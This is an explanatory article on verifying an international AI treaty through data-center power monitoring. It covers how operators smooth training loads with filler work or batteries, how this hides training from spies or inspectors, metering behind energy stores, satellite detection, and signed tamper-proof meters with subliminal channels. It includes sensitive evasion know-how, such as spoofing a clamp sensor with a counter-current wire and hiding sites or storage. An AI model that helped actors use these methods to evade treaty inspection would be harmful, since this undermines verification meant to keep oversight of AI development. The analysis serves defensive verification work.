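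Product specifications also show that powerline filters usually work only at frequencies of thousands of hertz or higher. A filter in ETS-Lindgren's *EMP Commercial and Defense Tempest Powerline Filters* is rated for 100 dB of reduction, but only from 14,000 Hz upward. Another, listed on the equipment marketplace DirectIndustry, starts to take effect at 3,000 or 5,000 Hz. The manufacturer Astrodyne TDI gives 14,000 or 100,000 Hz as the usual starting points, but notes that some filters reach lower.

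A filter that reached much lower would still miss the training rhythm. On a cable carrying alternating current, the rhythm appears as a slow change in the size of the 60 Hz wave. If the size varies by a fraction *m* once a second, the current is proportional to

(1 + *m* cos 2π*t*) × cos(2π × 60*t*) = cos(2π × 60*t*) + (*m*/2) cos(2π × 61*t*) + (*m*/2) cos(2π × 59*t*)

The rhythm therefore travels along the cable at 59 and 61 Hz. To remove it, a filter would have to block those two frequencies and pass 60 Hz at full power. Any device that did this would have to store energy, absorbing the excess in every low phase and supplying the missing energy in every high one.

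Filters still protect secrets such as encryption keys, which leak through fast signals, and security engineers have had good reason to concentrate on those. The Shannon–Hartley theorem limits the information that a channel can carry to

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

bits a second, where *B* is the range of frequencies available and *S*/*N* is the ratio of signal power to noise power. A slow signal has a small *B*, so it carries little. MIRI calculates that leaking a model with 70 billion weights at 5,000 bits a second would take more than three years, and a signal that changes once a second is far slower than that. Someone guarding the weights can ignore it.

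MIRI's paper on stopping operators from smuggling data past inspectors also suggests injecting noise into the power cables. It estimates that this would reduce leakage to tens of bits a second per cable. That is a good result against smuggling, but whether a site is training is a single bit of information, so the remaining leakage is still far more than a spy needs to learn when a training run began.

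### The SL5 draft standard

The most detailed public plan for protecting AI data centers against states is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues from March 2026. (Lisa Thiergart also co-wrote the 2024 study of treaty verification with Scher.) The draft concentrates on measures that take years to arrange, so that AI companies could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

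Any system with network access to protected information would have to sit in a "Red Zone", a space built to the rules US intelligence agencies use for rooms that hold classified material. Red Zones need TEMPEST countermeasures: radio shielding, wired equipment only, and "dedicated power conditioning" to prevent power-line analysis. Racks that process the most sensitive models also need enclosures that meet National Security Agency (NSA) specification 94-106.

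The enclosure rule matters because a room built to the intelligence agencies' rules does not by itself keep radio signals in, according to In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*. The NSA's 1994 specification requires shielding on all six sides, with filters on whatever passes through. Its requirements for low-frequency fields go down only to about 1,000 Hz, about a thousand times the frequency of the training rhythm.

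The draft has three physical-protection controls. One restricts who may enter without an escort, another requires entrances with interlocking doors, and the third repeats the requirement for shielding and power conditioning. None of them mentions slow power patterns or specifies a frequency range for the conditioning, a limit on how quickly the site's load may change, or a size for an energy store.

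Read literally, a requirement to prevent power-line analysis would include hiding the training rhythm. In practice, an operator could install a TEMPEST filter and satisfy an auditor, yet anyone with a current clamp on the cable outside could still detect the rhythm. The omission may be deliberate. Thiergart and colleagues list the assets to protect as models, research and software, and the models' inputs and outputs, but not the timing or size of a training run. Some of this could change in later versions, since the draft leaves open how much the shielded racks must block and how to separate power supplies that several Red Zones share.

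### Why operators smooth training loads anyway

Power fluctuations from AI training can damage the grid, so operators have a strong reason to mask them even if they aren't worried about spies. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), a paper by staff of Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, reports measurements from a large training job whose power fluctuations lay mostly between 0.2 and 3 Hz. Parts of the grid naturally oscillate at similar frequencies. Below 1 Hz, power can surge back and forth between distant regions. Between about 1 and 2.5 Hz, neighboring generators can swing against each other, and from about 7 Hz upward, the shafts of large turbines can twist. A load that pulses at one of these frequencies adds to the motion with every cycle.

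In January 2019 a faulty generating unit in Florida caused a grid oscillation at about 0.25 Hz, with a driving force of roughly 200 MW, that stopped only when operators disconnected the unit. *EasyRider* reports that generators hundreds of miles away were damaged, but Choukse and colleagues describe no serious disruption. They worry more about the future, because the synchronized part of a large training load could be much greater than 200 MW. Siemens Energy's *Impact of the AI datacenter on the nearby generation plant* (2025) also warns of damage to nearby turbines and generators, although the company sells equipment to prevent it.

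Utilities can limit how fast a site's load rises and falls, how much it fluctuates in the short term, and how much of that fluctuation falls in a critical frequency band, such as 0.1 to 20 Hz. That band includes all the frequencies at which inspectors would look for training. According to *EasyRider*, some data center projects have already failed to get approval because of this instability.

The swings also wear out the operator's own equipment. *Balance of power*, by Google engineers Gan and Ranganathan (2025), describes swings of tens of megawatts that can repeat every few seconds for months. These can set off a site's backup batteries by mistake and shorten the batteries' lives, and they made the temperature of Google's chips rise and fall by about 20 °C.

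### Filling the dips with extra work

The simplest way to smooth the load is to run extra work on the chips while they wait for the network. Microsoft's version, Firefly, runs a second program on each chip alongside the training job. It monitors the chip's activity and starts multiplying matrices as soon as the activity drops. Firefly slowed training by less than 5%, but it needed many ordinary processors to read the chips' activity every millisecond.

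Filler work is hard to time because it must start quickly when a chip goes idle and stop when training resumes. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a program that repeatedly sends the chip a tiny task and times it. The program adds filler work when the task returns quickly, which means the chip is idle, and stops adding it when the task has to wait. It reacts within about five milliseconds.

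NVIDIA has built a similar function into its chips. The operator sets a minimum power level, and the chip burns extra energy whenever its real work would draw less. Choukse and colleagues simulated a minimum of 90% of rated power on a training job they had measured, and found that this increased the job's energy use by 10.5%. Chips can also briefly exceed their rating by 10%, so their power draw can still vary by at least 20% of the rating. At a 100 MW site, that could be a 20 MW swing.

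Sources disagree about how long this hardware lasts. Choukse and colleagues, some of whom work for NVIDIA, call its lifetime reasonable compared with the usual five years for a chip. Oracle, in an article promoting its own software, says it lasts one to two years.

Google instead rearranges the real work. Its compiler, which translates a model into instructions for the chip, finds the points where chips will wait for each other and spreads the activity around them more evenly. This cut power swings by almost half and slowed the work by less than 1%. The method helps the grid but is a poor mask, because halving the fluctuation barely affects the detector that Kimpson and colleagues tested.

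At the 100 MW site, filling every dip would take an extra 30 MW for 35% of the time, or 10.5 MW on average. This would raise energy use by 12% and cost about $9 million a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The chips themselves would draw steadier power, so the rhythm would be weaker at any meter in the building, including one right beside the chips.

The filling has to be very good, however, because even a shallow regular cycle can stand out from the fluctuations around it. Kimpson and colleagues simulated an operator who raised the low phase toward the high one, and their tracker still detected every run at every setting they tried.

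Training that did not need synchronization would not produce this rhythm in power draw. Choukse and colleagues encourage AI developers to look for less synchronized training methods for the sake of the grid, but existing methods of this kind can make training less accurate or slower to converge.

### Storing energy between the chips and the grid

An energy store charges while the chips draw little power and discharges while they draw a lot. It wastes much less energy than filler work and doesn't change the training job.

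The size of store needed follows from the shape of the load. Suppose the load swings by Δ*P*, repeats every *T* seconds and spends a share ρ of each cycle at the high level. A perfectly flat draw from the grid would equal the average load, which lies (1 − ρ)Δ*P* below the peak. The store has to supply that difference for ρ*T* seconds, so it needs

*E* = Δ*P* × ρ(1 − ρ) × *T*

For the 100 MW site, this is 30 MW × 0.65 × 0.35 × 1 second ≈ 6.8 megajoules (MJ), or 1.9 kilowatt-hours (kWh), about as much as four electric-bicycle batteries hold. But the store has to deliver that energy at 10.5 MW and take it back at 19.5 MW, changing direction twice a second, so its size and price depend on power rather than energy.

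*EasyRider* shows the same imbalance in hardware. Its Stanford developers built a 10-kilowatt unit that sits in front of a rack of chips. Capacitors and coils absorb power changes shorter than about 50 milliseconds, and a battery handles the longer ones. The developers had to choose a battery that could deliver enough power, so the unit uses less than 1% of the energy the battery can hold. The parts cost about $0.35 per watt, which would come to $35 million for the 100 MW site. For a current NVIDIA rack, they would cost less than 1.25% of the rack's estimated price. The developers project that the battery would last about 10 to 60 years, depending on how deep and frequent the power swings are.

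NVIDIA already ships a smaller energy store. Its *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes power supplies with capacitors that hold 65 joules per chip, and reports that they cut peak grid draw by 30% while a language model was training. The example site needs a similar amount, 68 joules for each of its 100,000 H100s, but the GB300's chips draw much more power, so their swings can be larger too. According to *EasyRider*, the capacitors also cover only about 60 milliseconds.

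Different kinds of energy storage can be combined. Supercapacitors, which hold more energy than ordinary capacitors, can charge and discharge very often with little wear, but *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) notes that they cannot supply power for minutes. *Grid-Mode-Aware AI Data Center Power Smoothing via Bayesian-Optimized Hybrid Energy Storage System* (November 2026) therefore pairs a supercapacitor with a battery and divides the fluctuations between them by frequency.

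A battery's reaction time limits how well it can flatten a site's power draw. If the battery at the example site reacts 50 milliseconds late, it is still charging when the chips return to full power, so the grid briefly supplies 119.5 MW. When the chips pause, the battery is still discharging, and the grid's share drops briefly to 59.5 MW. These spikes and dips repeat every second and preserve about 31% of the original one-second signal. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) describes batteries as promising for this task but the design of their controls as an open problem.

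To hide training from a spy, an operator may need energy storage that flattens the load more than the utility requires. *EasyRider*'s prototype limits changes in grid power to 10% of the rack's rating per second, which roughly averages the load over ten seconds. At the example site, this would leave a ripple of 6.8 MJ / 10 s ≈ 0.7 MW. That is less than 1% of the load and harmless to a generator, but it still repeats once a second. Kimpson and colleagues assume meter noise of about 0.5% of the average reading. With such a meter, the ripple would be roughly calculated at more than ten times the noise in a 16-second spectrum, if no other equipment at the site fluctuates at the same rate.

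### Hiding slow changes

The energy needed grows in proportion to the time the store has to cover. The trace used to test *EasyRider* has its deepest dips every 22 seconds, and a training run can stop completely for minutes or days, for example after a fault. The table applies these durations to the 100 MW site. For the stops, it assumes that the load falls from its average of 89.5 MW to zero. Idle chips draw some power, so real stops would need somewhat less stored energy.

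| Pattern to hide | Energy the store must hold |
|---|---|
| A 30 MW swing every second | 1.9 kWh |
| The same swing every 22 seconds | 42 kWh |
| A five-minute stop | 7,500 kWh |
| A one-day stop | 2,150,000 kWh |

Hiding a one-day stop takes about 2,150 megawatt-hours (MWh) of storage, over a million times as much as hiding the training rhythm. The store would also have to start empty, because it hides the stop by absorbing the power the chips no longer use. It would then be full and could not hide a second stop until it had discharged. A store can change when the site draws energy, but over a long enough period the site still draws what it consumes plus the store's losses.

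Burning the energy avoids this problem. A load bank, a set of large resistors that engineers use to test backup generators, turns electricity into heat. Running one at 89.5 MW for a day, or giving idle chips filler work that draws as much, would use the same 2,150 MWh and cost about $215,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is small compared with the cost of a training run that occupies 100,000 chips. A determined operator could therefore hide slow changes too, but would pay for the electricity each time.

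Filler load is worse than storage for an inspector who relies on total energy. An operator who always runs enough filler to keep the site's power constant could later replace some of that filler with secret training without changing the total.

Research on household electricity meters reached a similar conclusion about storage. A smart meter that reports every few minutes can reveal when people cook, sleep or go on holiday, and a home battery can blur the pattern. Information theorists measure the leakage as the number of bits each reading reveals about the household's actual use. They found that leakage falls as the battery grows, but no battery of finite size removes it completely.

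A simple case shows why. Suppose that a home needs either no electricity or one unit in each period, with equal probability. Without a battery, every reading reveals one bit. Now add a battery with room for *B* units, and a controller that tosses a coin to decide whether to buy a unit whenever it has a choice. It has no choice in two situations:

- The battery is empty and the home needs a unit, so the controller must buy one.
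- The battery is full and the home needs nothing, so the controller cannot buy one.

With this rule, the battery is equally often at each of its *B* + 1 levels, and the leakage works out at

1/(*B* + 1) bits per reading

A battery that can store one unit of energy halves the information leakage, and one that can store nine units cuts it to a tenth. Cleverer charging rules reduce the leakage further, but some information still leaks because the battery is sometimes empty or full.

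The same mechanism applies to a data center, but the numbers do not, because a data center's load is much more regular than a series of coin tosses. A one-second cycle barely changes how full a large battery is, so the battery never reaches its limits and can hide the cycle indefinitely. If the chips stop for several hours, almost any battery will fill up, and from then on the meter will show that the chips are idle.

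### Why a battery says little about intent

Honest operators have many reasons to install a large battery at a data center, though an inspector might suspect that it is there to hide something. NVIDIA's *Designing Production-Ready Battery Energy Storage Systems for AI Factories* lists several, including keeping the site stable through grid faults, coordinating with on-site generators and smoothing any power fluctuations the racks let through. A battery can also shorten the wait for a grid connection, because many utilities offer a faster process to sites that can adjust their demand.

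A battery that can power the example site for five minutes holds nearly 4,000 times the energy needed to mask the training rhythm by flattening it. But *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* points out that ordinary backup batteries, unlike dedicated ones, are not meant for constant smoothing.

The inspector could instead look for smoothing that goes well beyond what the utility demands. This would be slightly better evidence, but it also has innocent explanations. A perfectly flat load at the example site would lower its peak from 100 MW to 89.5 MW, and the operator could use the difference to run more chips on the same grid connection. An operator preparing for SL5 might also want a flat load while complying fully with the treaty.

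## When masking defeats monitoring and when it does not

Energy storage that flattens a data center's load hides the training rhythm from some observers but not others, depending on where and how often they measure the power.

### What each observer sees

Electricity enters the 100 MW site through its grid connection, passes the energy store and continues to the racks. The table, ordered from the chips outward, compares the example training run without masking to the same run with a store that keeps grid draw perfectly flat.

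| Where the observer looks | Without masking | With a store that flattens the site's load |
|---|---|---|
| Feed to one rack | Falls by 30% once a second | The same, unless the store is inside the rack |
| Cable between the chips and the store | Swings between 100 and 70 MW | The same |
| Cable to the store itself | Nothing, because the store is idle | 10.5 MW out, then 19.5 MW in, once a second |
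| Grid connection | Swings between 100 and 70 MW | A steady 89.5 MW |
| The utility's hourly records | 89.5 MWh each hour | The same, plus the store's losses |
| Satellite images of cooling and generators | Equipment for about 100 MW | The same |

Masking removes the rhythm in the power draw only at the grid connection. A spy can reach that cable from outside the fence, so an operator would want the power draw there to be flat. But the grid connection is also the most convenient place for an inspector's meter, because there are few cables to cover and nobody has to enter the building.

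Masking removes almost no information from utility records, because hourly totals never contained the rhythm and an energy store can shift only a little energy between hours. A battery that could run the example site for five minutes holds about 0.35% of the site's daily use. On average, about 6.8 MW flows in and out of the store, so if it wastes a tenth of this, the site draws an extra 0.7 MW. An inspector with only these records still learns the total, but as Kimpson and colleagues showed, the total puts only a loose limit on hidden computing.

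Filler work, by contrast, changes how much power the chips draw, so an inspector can't avoid its effect by moving the meter. An operator that wants to hide its load from spies but not from inspectors should therefore choose storage.

### Metering behind the store

Kimpson and colleagues suggest two ways to recover the rhythm when a store has flattened the grid connection. The inspector can put a meter between the store and the chips, or on the store itself. They did not simulate either option, but the argument needs little more than conservation of energy. Let *C* be the power the chips draw, *G* the power from the grid and *S* the power from the store, with *S* negative while the store charges. Ignoring losses and other equipment, at every moment

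*C* = *G* + *S*

If the store keeps *G* constant, every rise and fall in *C* has to appear in *S*. The more of training's power variation the store keeps off the grid, the more of it can be measured on the store's own cable.

The equation also means that an inspector with meters on the grid connection and the store can add the two readings to get the chips' load. Both meters could stay in the site's electrical yard, away from the computers. Switching off the store would not help a cheating operator, because the rhythm would return to the grid connection. A third meter on the chip side would provide a check, since its reading should equal the sum of the other two, apart from losses. If it doesn't, there may be an undeclared load or a second store between the meters.

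This works as long as the energy store serves the whole site or a row of racks. Kimpson and colleagues note that if the store is inside the racks, the meter has to be closer to the chips than their method assumes. This problem may become common, because although the capacitors in NVIDIA's GB300 racks are too small to flatten a one-second cycle completely, a later version could store more energy.

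Metering individual racks takes many more instruments. With 32 H100s per rack, the example site would have about 3,100 racks. Inspectors could meter a random sample, though. If a training run occupies a share *f* of the racks and the inspectors meter *n* of them, the chance that at least one meter is on the run is approximately

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a run uses a tenth of the racks, 44 randomly placed meters give a 99% chance that at least one is on a rack in the run. MIRI calculates the odds for random hardware inspections the same way. The operator must not know which racks have meters, or it will train on the others. Inspectors might therefore have to fit identical sealed boxes to every rack and put meters in only some of them.

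A cheating operator could also hide storage inside the servers, downstream of every meter. The example site needs only 68 joules of storage per chip, so the parts could pass for ordinary power-supply capacitors. Inspectors could ask the operator to run a known training job and check that its power rhythm appears on their meters, but an operator that can switch off the hidden storage would pass this test. Inspectors would probably also have to open some servers.

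With those precautions, masking and monitoring can coexist at a declared site, meaning one that the host state has reported and opened to inspectors. The operator flattens the load as seen from outside the fence, while the inspector measures the original load inside. The inspector's data then contains the pattern the operator is hiding, so the meter's transmissions have to be protected too.

### Sites that admit no meter

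Inspectors will not have access to meter the power at an undeclared site, so other states must rely on national technical means, such as satellites, and on any electricity data they can obtain. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest getting grid data through espionage or using devices that measure activity on the grid. They also list ways to evade this monitoring, including masking the site's energy use and building the data center inside a power plant.

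Smoothing removes some evidence here. Without it, a 30 MW swing would pass into the grid every second, where someone else's instruments might pick it up. An aluminum smelter should not produce such a pattern, so the swing would be a good reason to look more closely at a building declared as one. If lawful data centers routinely smooth their loads, whether to protect the grid or to prepare for SL5, then flat loads and orders for fast batteries are normal, and the operator of an unlawful site can hide its power swings without attracting attention.

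Even so, inspectors would probably gain little if lawful sites stopped smoothing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centers, estimates in its *Methodology* that they cost $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, or about $3.8 billion for 100 MW. At the parts price reported for *EasyRider*, smoothing that load would cost about $35 million, less than 1% of the total. A state willing to build a secret data center would pay that whether or not lawful operators smoothed their loads. The state could explain its batteries more easily if lawful sites used them too, but it would still have to explain 100,000 AI chips.

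A data center's average load is much harder to hide than its fluctuations. Energy storage does not change the average, and nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. The example site must remove about 89.5 MW of heat around the clock, and the cooling equipment usually stands outdoors.

### What satellites and electricity records can find

To find data centers in satellite images, Epoch AI looks for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that warehouses and factories rarely have. It estimates how much power the computers can use from the type and size of the cooling equipment, and it expects about 80% of these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. This also works in China, where Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, uses images, company disclosures and other data to estimate that a site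 in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of computing equipment, equivalent to about 81,000 H100s.

As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. This estimate is weak evidence of how many hidden sites a government could find. Epoch AI starts from company announcements, news reports and earlier research, then checks permits, and the builders of a secret site would try to avoid leaving any of these. It also concentrates on large sites, and acknowledges that those below 100 MW could add up to significant computing capacity. But an intelligence agency has better satellites and sources that Epoch AI lacks.

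The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds that ordinary satellite photographs are good for following construction at a known location, but poor for finding data centers from scratch or following their operation. The photographs show much less once a building has its roof. During construction at a site in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, the developer announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations.

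Heat shows somewhat more. *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), from the satellite company SatVu, advertises thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 meters that show which chillers and substations are active and when a site starts work. These are a vendor's claims, but an energy store would not hide the evidence they describe. Filler work would hide it, because it keeps the chillers busy when the chips would otherwise be idle. Thermal images also do not show what the chips are calculating.

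Electricity records, unlike photographs, show a large, steady load even in a building with no visible cooling, but many lawful businesses have such loads. *How to Catch a GPU* lists 137 American cryptocurrency mines among them, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW. It also points out that an operator can avoid the records by generating its own power. However, the generating equipment can be visible from the air. Aerial photographs in 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, where the company had been offered permits for 15, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A hidden site that leaves the grid therefore has to conceal a power plant too, or be located inside an existing one.

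Small sites are the main problem. The next table lists the visible signs that *How to Catch a GPU* describes and the time each site would need to reach two limits, assuming, as before, that each H100 achieves about 40% of its rated speed.

| Size of site | Cooling equipment visible from above | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s, about 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | 7 hours | 29 days |
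| 10,000 H100s, about 10 MW | Cooling towers or chillers too large for the building | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 H100s, about 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 H100s, about 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 79 years |

Satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 MW if nobody tries to hide them, though this figure comes from a single study, in which an automated classifier found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. This may be enough for a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, because the sites it misses would need years to reach that limit. But a 1 MW site that looks like a hospital from above could take only a month to pass 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training. Reading the site's power rhythm from the public grid would be difficult even without a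 mask, because its power would swing by only about 0.3 MW.

Deliberate concealment can keep larger sites hidden. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though it considers the upper end difficult to conceal. Chip records put a rough limit on how many chips could be hidden. Of about 20.2 million AI chips produced, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, and *How to Catch a GPU* guesses that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for.

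An operator could try to hide the heat in the sea. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, calculate how much a submerged cluster would warm the water above it. If a current of speed *v* carries the heat away through a layer of width *w* and depth *d*, the water warms by

Δ*T* = *Q* / (*c* × *v* × *w* × *d*)

where *Q* is the heat released each second and *c* is the energy needed to warm a cubic meter of seawater by one degree. For a 200 MW cluster 100 meters wide, with heat mixing through the top 10 meters, a current of 0.17 meters per second keeps the warming to about 0.3 °C. Natural variation is at least that large, and currents off open coasts are usually faster. A satellite would therefore probably miss it.

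Building and maintaining the cluster would be harder to hide. Only about 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle the power cables required. Other states can track these ships. Large training runs also need frequent repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run about once every three hours. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheating state would do better to build underground or disguise the site as ordinary industry. They add that aggressive countermeasures, such as closing an area of sea to fishing boats, attract suspicion. Power smoothing does not attract suspicion in this way because many lawful sites also have a reason to do it.

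Masking does the most harm when other states have found a suspicious site but cannot enter it. Suppose satellites show a large building with a 100 MW supply, and the host state says it is a smelter. A one-second rhythm on the power line would cast serious doubt on that claim. A flat load fits a smelter, a masked training run and a busy inference site about equally well, so someone has to inspect the site. Scher and colleagues already expect that inspectors might have to visit every aluminum smelter to make sure none has become a secret data center. Masking adds some time and travel if the treaty gives inspectors the right to make such visits, but without that right it may remove the only outside evidence of what the building does.

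### Shielding that helps inspectors

Masking can even make inspection more reliable. Some verification schemes use network taps, which intercept the data passing between chips or between a site and its users. Inspectors can then check whether the traffic matches the work the operator declared. This check fails if the operator can send data by an untapped route.

MIRI considered this problem in its May 2026 analysis of side channels, assuming that a state runs the data center, accepts inspectors, and will cheat wherever it thinks they won't notice. Such an operator could send hidden signals in many ways. Researchers have made ordinary memory chips transmit 100,000 bits a second by radio through a 15-centimeter concrete wall, and others have used ultrasound to send 17 million bits a second through six centimeters of steel. Power cables and cooling water can carry signals too.

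MIRI's example design puts a sheet-metal enclosure around each group of eight racks. Filters clean the power cables, and mounts and air gaps stop vibrations from spreading between racks. The cooling water falls through open air inside a tank, which breaks the column of water that would otherwise carry sound. Inspectors jam weak radio signals, listen for strong ones, and take some of the hardware apart without warning.

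MIRI would let the design leak a few thousand bits a second, because chips training together normally exchange huge amounts of data about once a second. An operator that accepts a somewhat worse model can train with much less communication, which narrows the margin. MIRI also argues that inspectors have an advantage over an ordinary security team, because they need to catch a cheating operator only once, while a security team has to stop every attempted theft.

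The shielding parts would cost roughly $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight racks, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. At about 140 kilowatts per rack, a 100 MW site would need about 90 groups, so its shielding would cost between $3 million and $13 million. Guards and inspections could easily cost more than the shielding. MIRI prices a rack at $4 million, so dismantling ten for one thorough inspection could destroy $40 million of hardware.

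These estimates are based on a three-week survey of published research, and MIRI describes the costing as work in progress. The power filters were especially hard to price because manufacturers mostly make them to order. Nobody has built a prototype, and MIRI expects that governments would want to build one and try to defeat it before relying on the design. The estimates are good evidence that shielding an untrusted data center need not be absurdly expensive, but they only weakly support the claim that this design would withstand a capable state.

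The shielding should not interfere with a power meter. The filters let slow changes in power through, so a meter on either side of them can record the training rhythm. If inspectors inject noise into the power cables to block hidden signals, they can subtract it from the readings because they know exactly what they injected. Other sensors would have to move inside the enclosure, including the antenna that Kimpson and colleagues propose for checking a chip's clock speed.

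An operator preparing for SL5 would want metal enclosures and power filters anyway, so one set of equipment might serve both security and treaty verification. The operator and the inspector would still disagree about who should supply it. The inspector would worry that an enclosure built by the operator had a hidden gap, and the operator would worry that jammers and sensors from a rival state contained a transmitter.

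## Building a meter that both sides can trust

A trusted meter has to satisfy both an inspector who expects the operator to falsify its readings and an operator who expects the inspector to hide a spying device inside it. Both suspicions are reasonable, because the meter sits unattended for years at a rival's most valuable data center. Engineers at American weapons laboratories faced the same problem with nuclear treaties and solved part of it decades ago.

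### What can go wrong with each part

A sensor measures the power, a clock timestamps each reading, and a housing protects the electronics. The meter uses a secret number, called the signing key, to attach a digital signature to the readings. Anyone can check this signature, but only someone with the key can produce it. Memory keeps a copy of the readings, and an outgoing link sends them to the inspector.

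| Part | What the inspector fears | What the operator fears |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | False readings, or a cable or generator that bypasses it | It measures faster than agreed and picks up other secrets |
| Housing | The operator opens it and alters the contents | It contains a microphone or a radio |
| Clock | The operator passes off old readings as new | The timing of messages serves as a code |
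| Signing key | The operator extracts it and signs invented readings | The inspector keeps a copy and signs invented violations |
| Memory | The operator cuts the link and erases the copy | It holds recordings for the inspector to collect later |
| Outgoing link | The operator blocks or alters messages | Messages carry extra data out, or commands come in |

A signature shows only that a reading came from the meter, so an operator can still manipulate what the sensor measures. Suppose the example site takes in its 100 MW at 34,500 volts. Each of the three supply conductors then carries about 1,670 amps while the chips calculate and 1,170 amps while they exchange results. A clamp-on sensor measures the net current through its opening. The operator could wind a thin wire through the opening 100 times and send 5 amps through it against the main current whenever the chips are calculating. With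 such a wire on each conductor, each clamp would read 500 amps too low, and the meter would sign a steady 70 MW. The inspector therefore has to seal a length of cable inside the housing along with the clamp.

Even with a sealed meter, the operator could power some chips by another route. A tenth of the example site needs 10 MW, or about 170 amps at this voltage, which cables a few centimeters thick can carry. Backup generators are a bigger worry because they are already on site. The inspector needs a wiring plan, a tour to check it, seals on unused connections and a meter on every generator.

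The operator's main worry is that the sensor samples too fast. The inspector needs only half-second averages, but a digital meter typically samples voltage and current thousands of times a second to calculate the power on an alternating-current cable. The operator can insist on an analog circuit that multiplies voltage by current and smooths the result before it reaches any component that can store or send data. A maliciously built chip after that circuit would then receive no finer detail than the agreed readings contain.

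The sensor also has to suit the place where it is installed. The coil that Gargiulo and Kulp clamped around a single chip's supply cable does not detect frequencies below 34 Hz. That cable carries direct current, so the coil misses the average power and the one-second rhythm. On an alternating-current cable, the coil would detect the rhythm, which appears there at 59 and 61 Hz.

The meter can use an ordinary quartz clock, which drifts by a second or two a day. That drift does not affect the measured training rhythm, and the inspector can correct it by comparing the time stamps with the times at which messages arrive. A satellite time receiver would keep the clock accurate, but it needs an antenna, which the operator has good reason to refuse.

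### Why encryption is not enough

The operator has to be able to read everything the meter sends off the site, and the inspector has to know that it is genuine. If the meter encrypts its readings so that only the inspector can read them, third parties cannot read them either, but the operator cannot check that the messages contain only power readings and not, for example, the transcript of a meeting. If the meter sends its readings unencrypted and unsigned, the operator can check them but can also change them.

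Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, worked on this problem for a proposed ban on all nuclear tests. Under the ban, the United States and the Soviet Union would have placed unattended seismic stations on each other's territory to detect underground explosions. The host state would worry that the stations were sending home more than seismic data, while the inspecting state would worry that the host had replaced the record of an explosion with one of quiet ground.

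The solution is called authentication without secrecy. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives an example with short messages. The station adds 16 zeros to the end of a 48-bit reading and encrypts all 64 bits together, so that changing any part of the encrypted message scrambles the whole decrypted message. The inspector decrypts the message and accepts it only if the 16 zeros are there. Of the 2⁶⁴ possible encrypted messages, 2⁴⁸ decrypt to something that ends in 16 zeros, so a forger's guess has a 1 in 2¹⁶ (65,536) chance of being accepted.

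With ordinary encryption, the key that lets the host state read these messages would also let it forge them. The host state could therefore receive the key only after each message had been sent, and would have to trust the station until then. Public-key encryption, invented in the 1970s, solved this problem with two keys. The station keeps the encryption key secret, and the host state gets the decryption key in advance, so it can read every message before passing it on but cannot forge one. A modern digital signature provides the same protection.

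A power meter could work in this way too. It would sign each batch of readings, the operator would read them, and the operator's own equipment would then encrypt them for transmission. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data*, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes a similar sequence for the Red Box, a device for monitoring nuclear warheads. The Red Box checks that the sensors are genuine and signs their data, and the host state reviews the data before forwarding it to the inspector. An operator might withhold unfavorable readings, but numbering the messages would reveal the omission. Sandia National Laboratories (2019) describes a protocol for treaty sensors that does this, so a missing message leaves a gap in the sequence.

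### The hidden channel

In 1978 the United States was considering a plan to let the Soviet Union count its Minuteman missiles without learning where they were. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) recounts that the missiles would have been spread over 1,000 silos, with digitally signed messages to prove how many silos were full. Simmons discovered that the signatures could carry hidden information. Ten hidden bits are enough to identify one silo in 1,000, so the signatures could have revealed the missile locations that the plan was supposed to keep secret. The United States never used the plan. Simmons blamed its high cost, not the hidden channel, according to ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018).

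The simplest version hides one bit. Suppose the station secretly has two encryption keys, A and B, and a message encrypted with either one decrypts to the same reading. The station uses key A to send a hidden 0 and key B to send a hidden 1. The host state decrypts the message, finds the reading it expected and lets it through. The inspector encrypts the reading with each key and learns the hidden bit by seeing which result matches the message. Simmons called this a subliminal channel. It slightly weakens the protection against forgery, because twice as many encrypted messages now count as genuine, so a guess succeeds once in 32,768 attempts.

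Digital signatures have room for much more. In a method by Taher ElGamal, on which later standards build, everyone knows a large prime number *p* and a base *w*. The meter has a secret key *u* and publishes *k* = *w*ᵘ (mod *p*), where "mod *p*" means the remainder after division by *p*. To sign a message *m*, the meter picks a fresh random number *r*, calculates

*x* = *w*ʳ (mod *p*)

and finds the *y* for which

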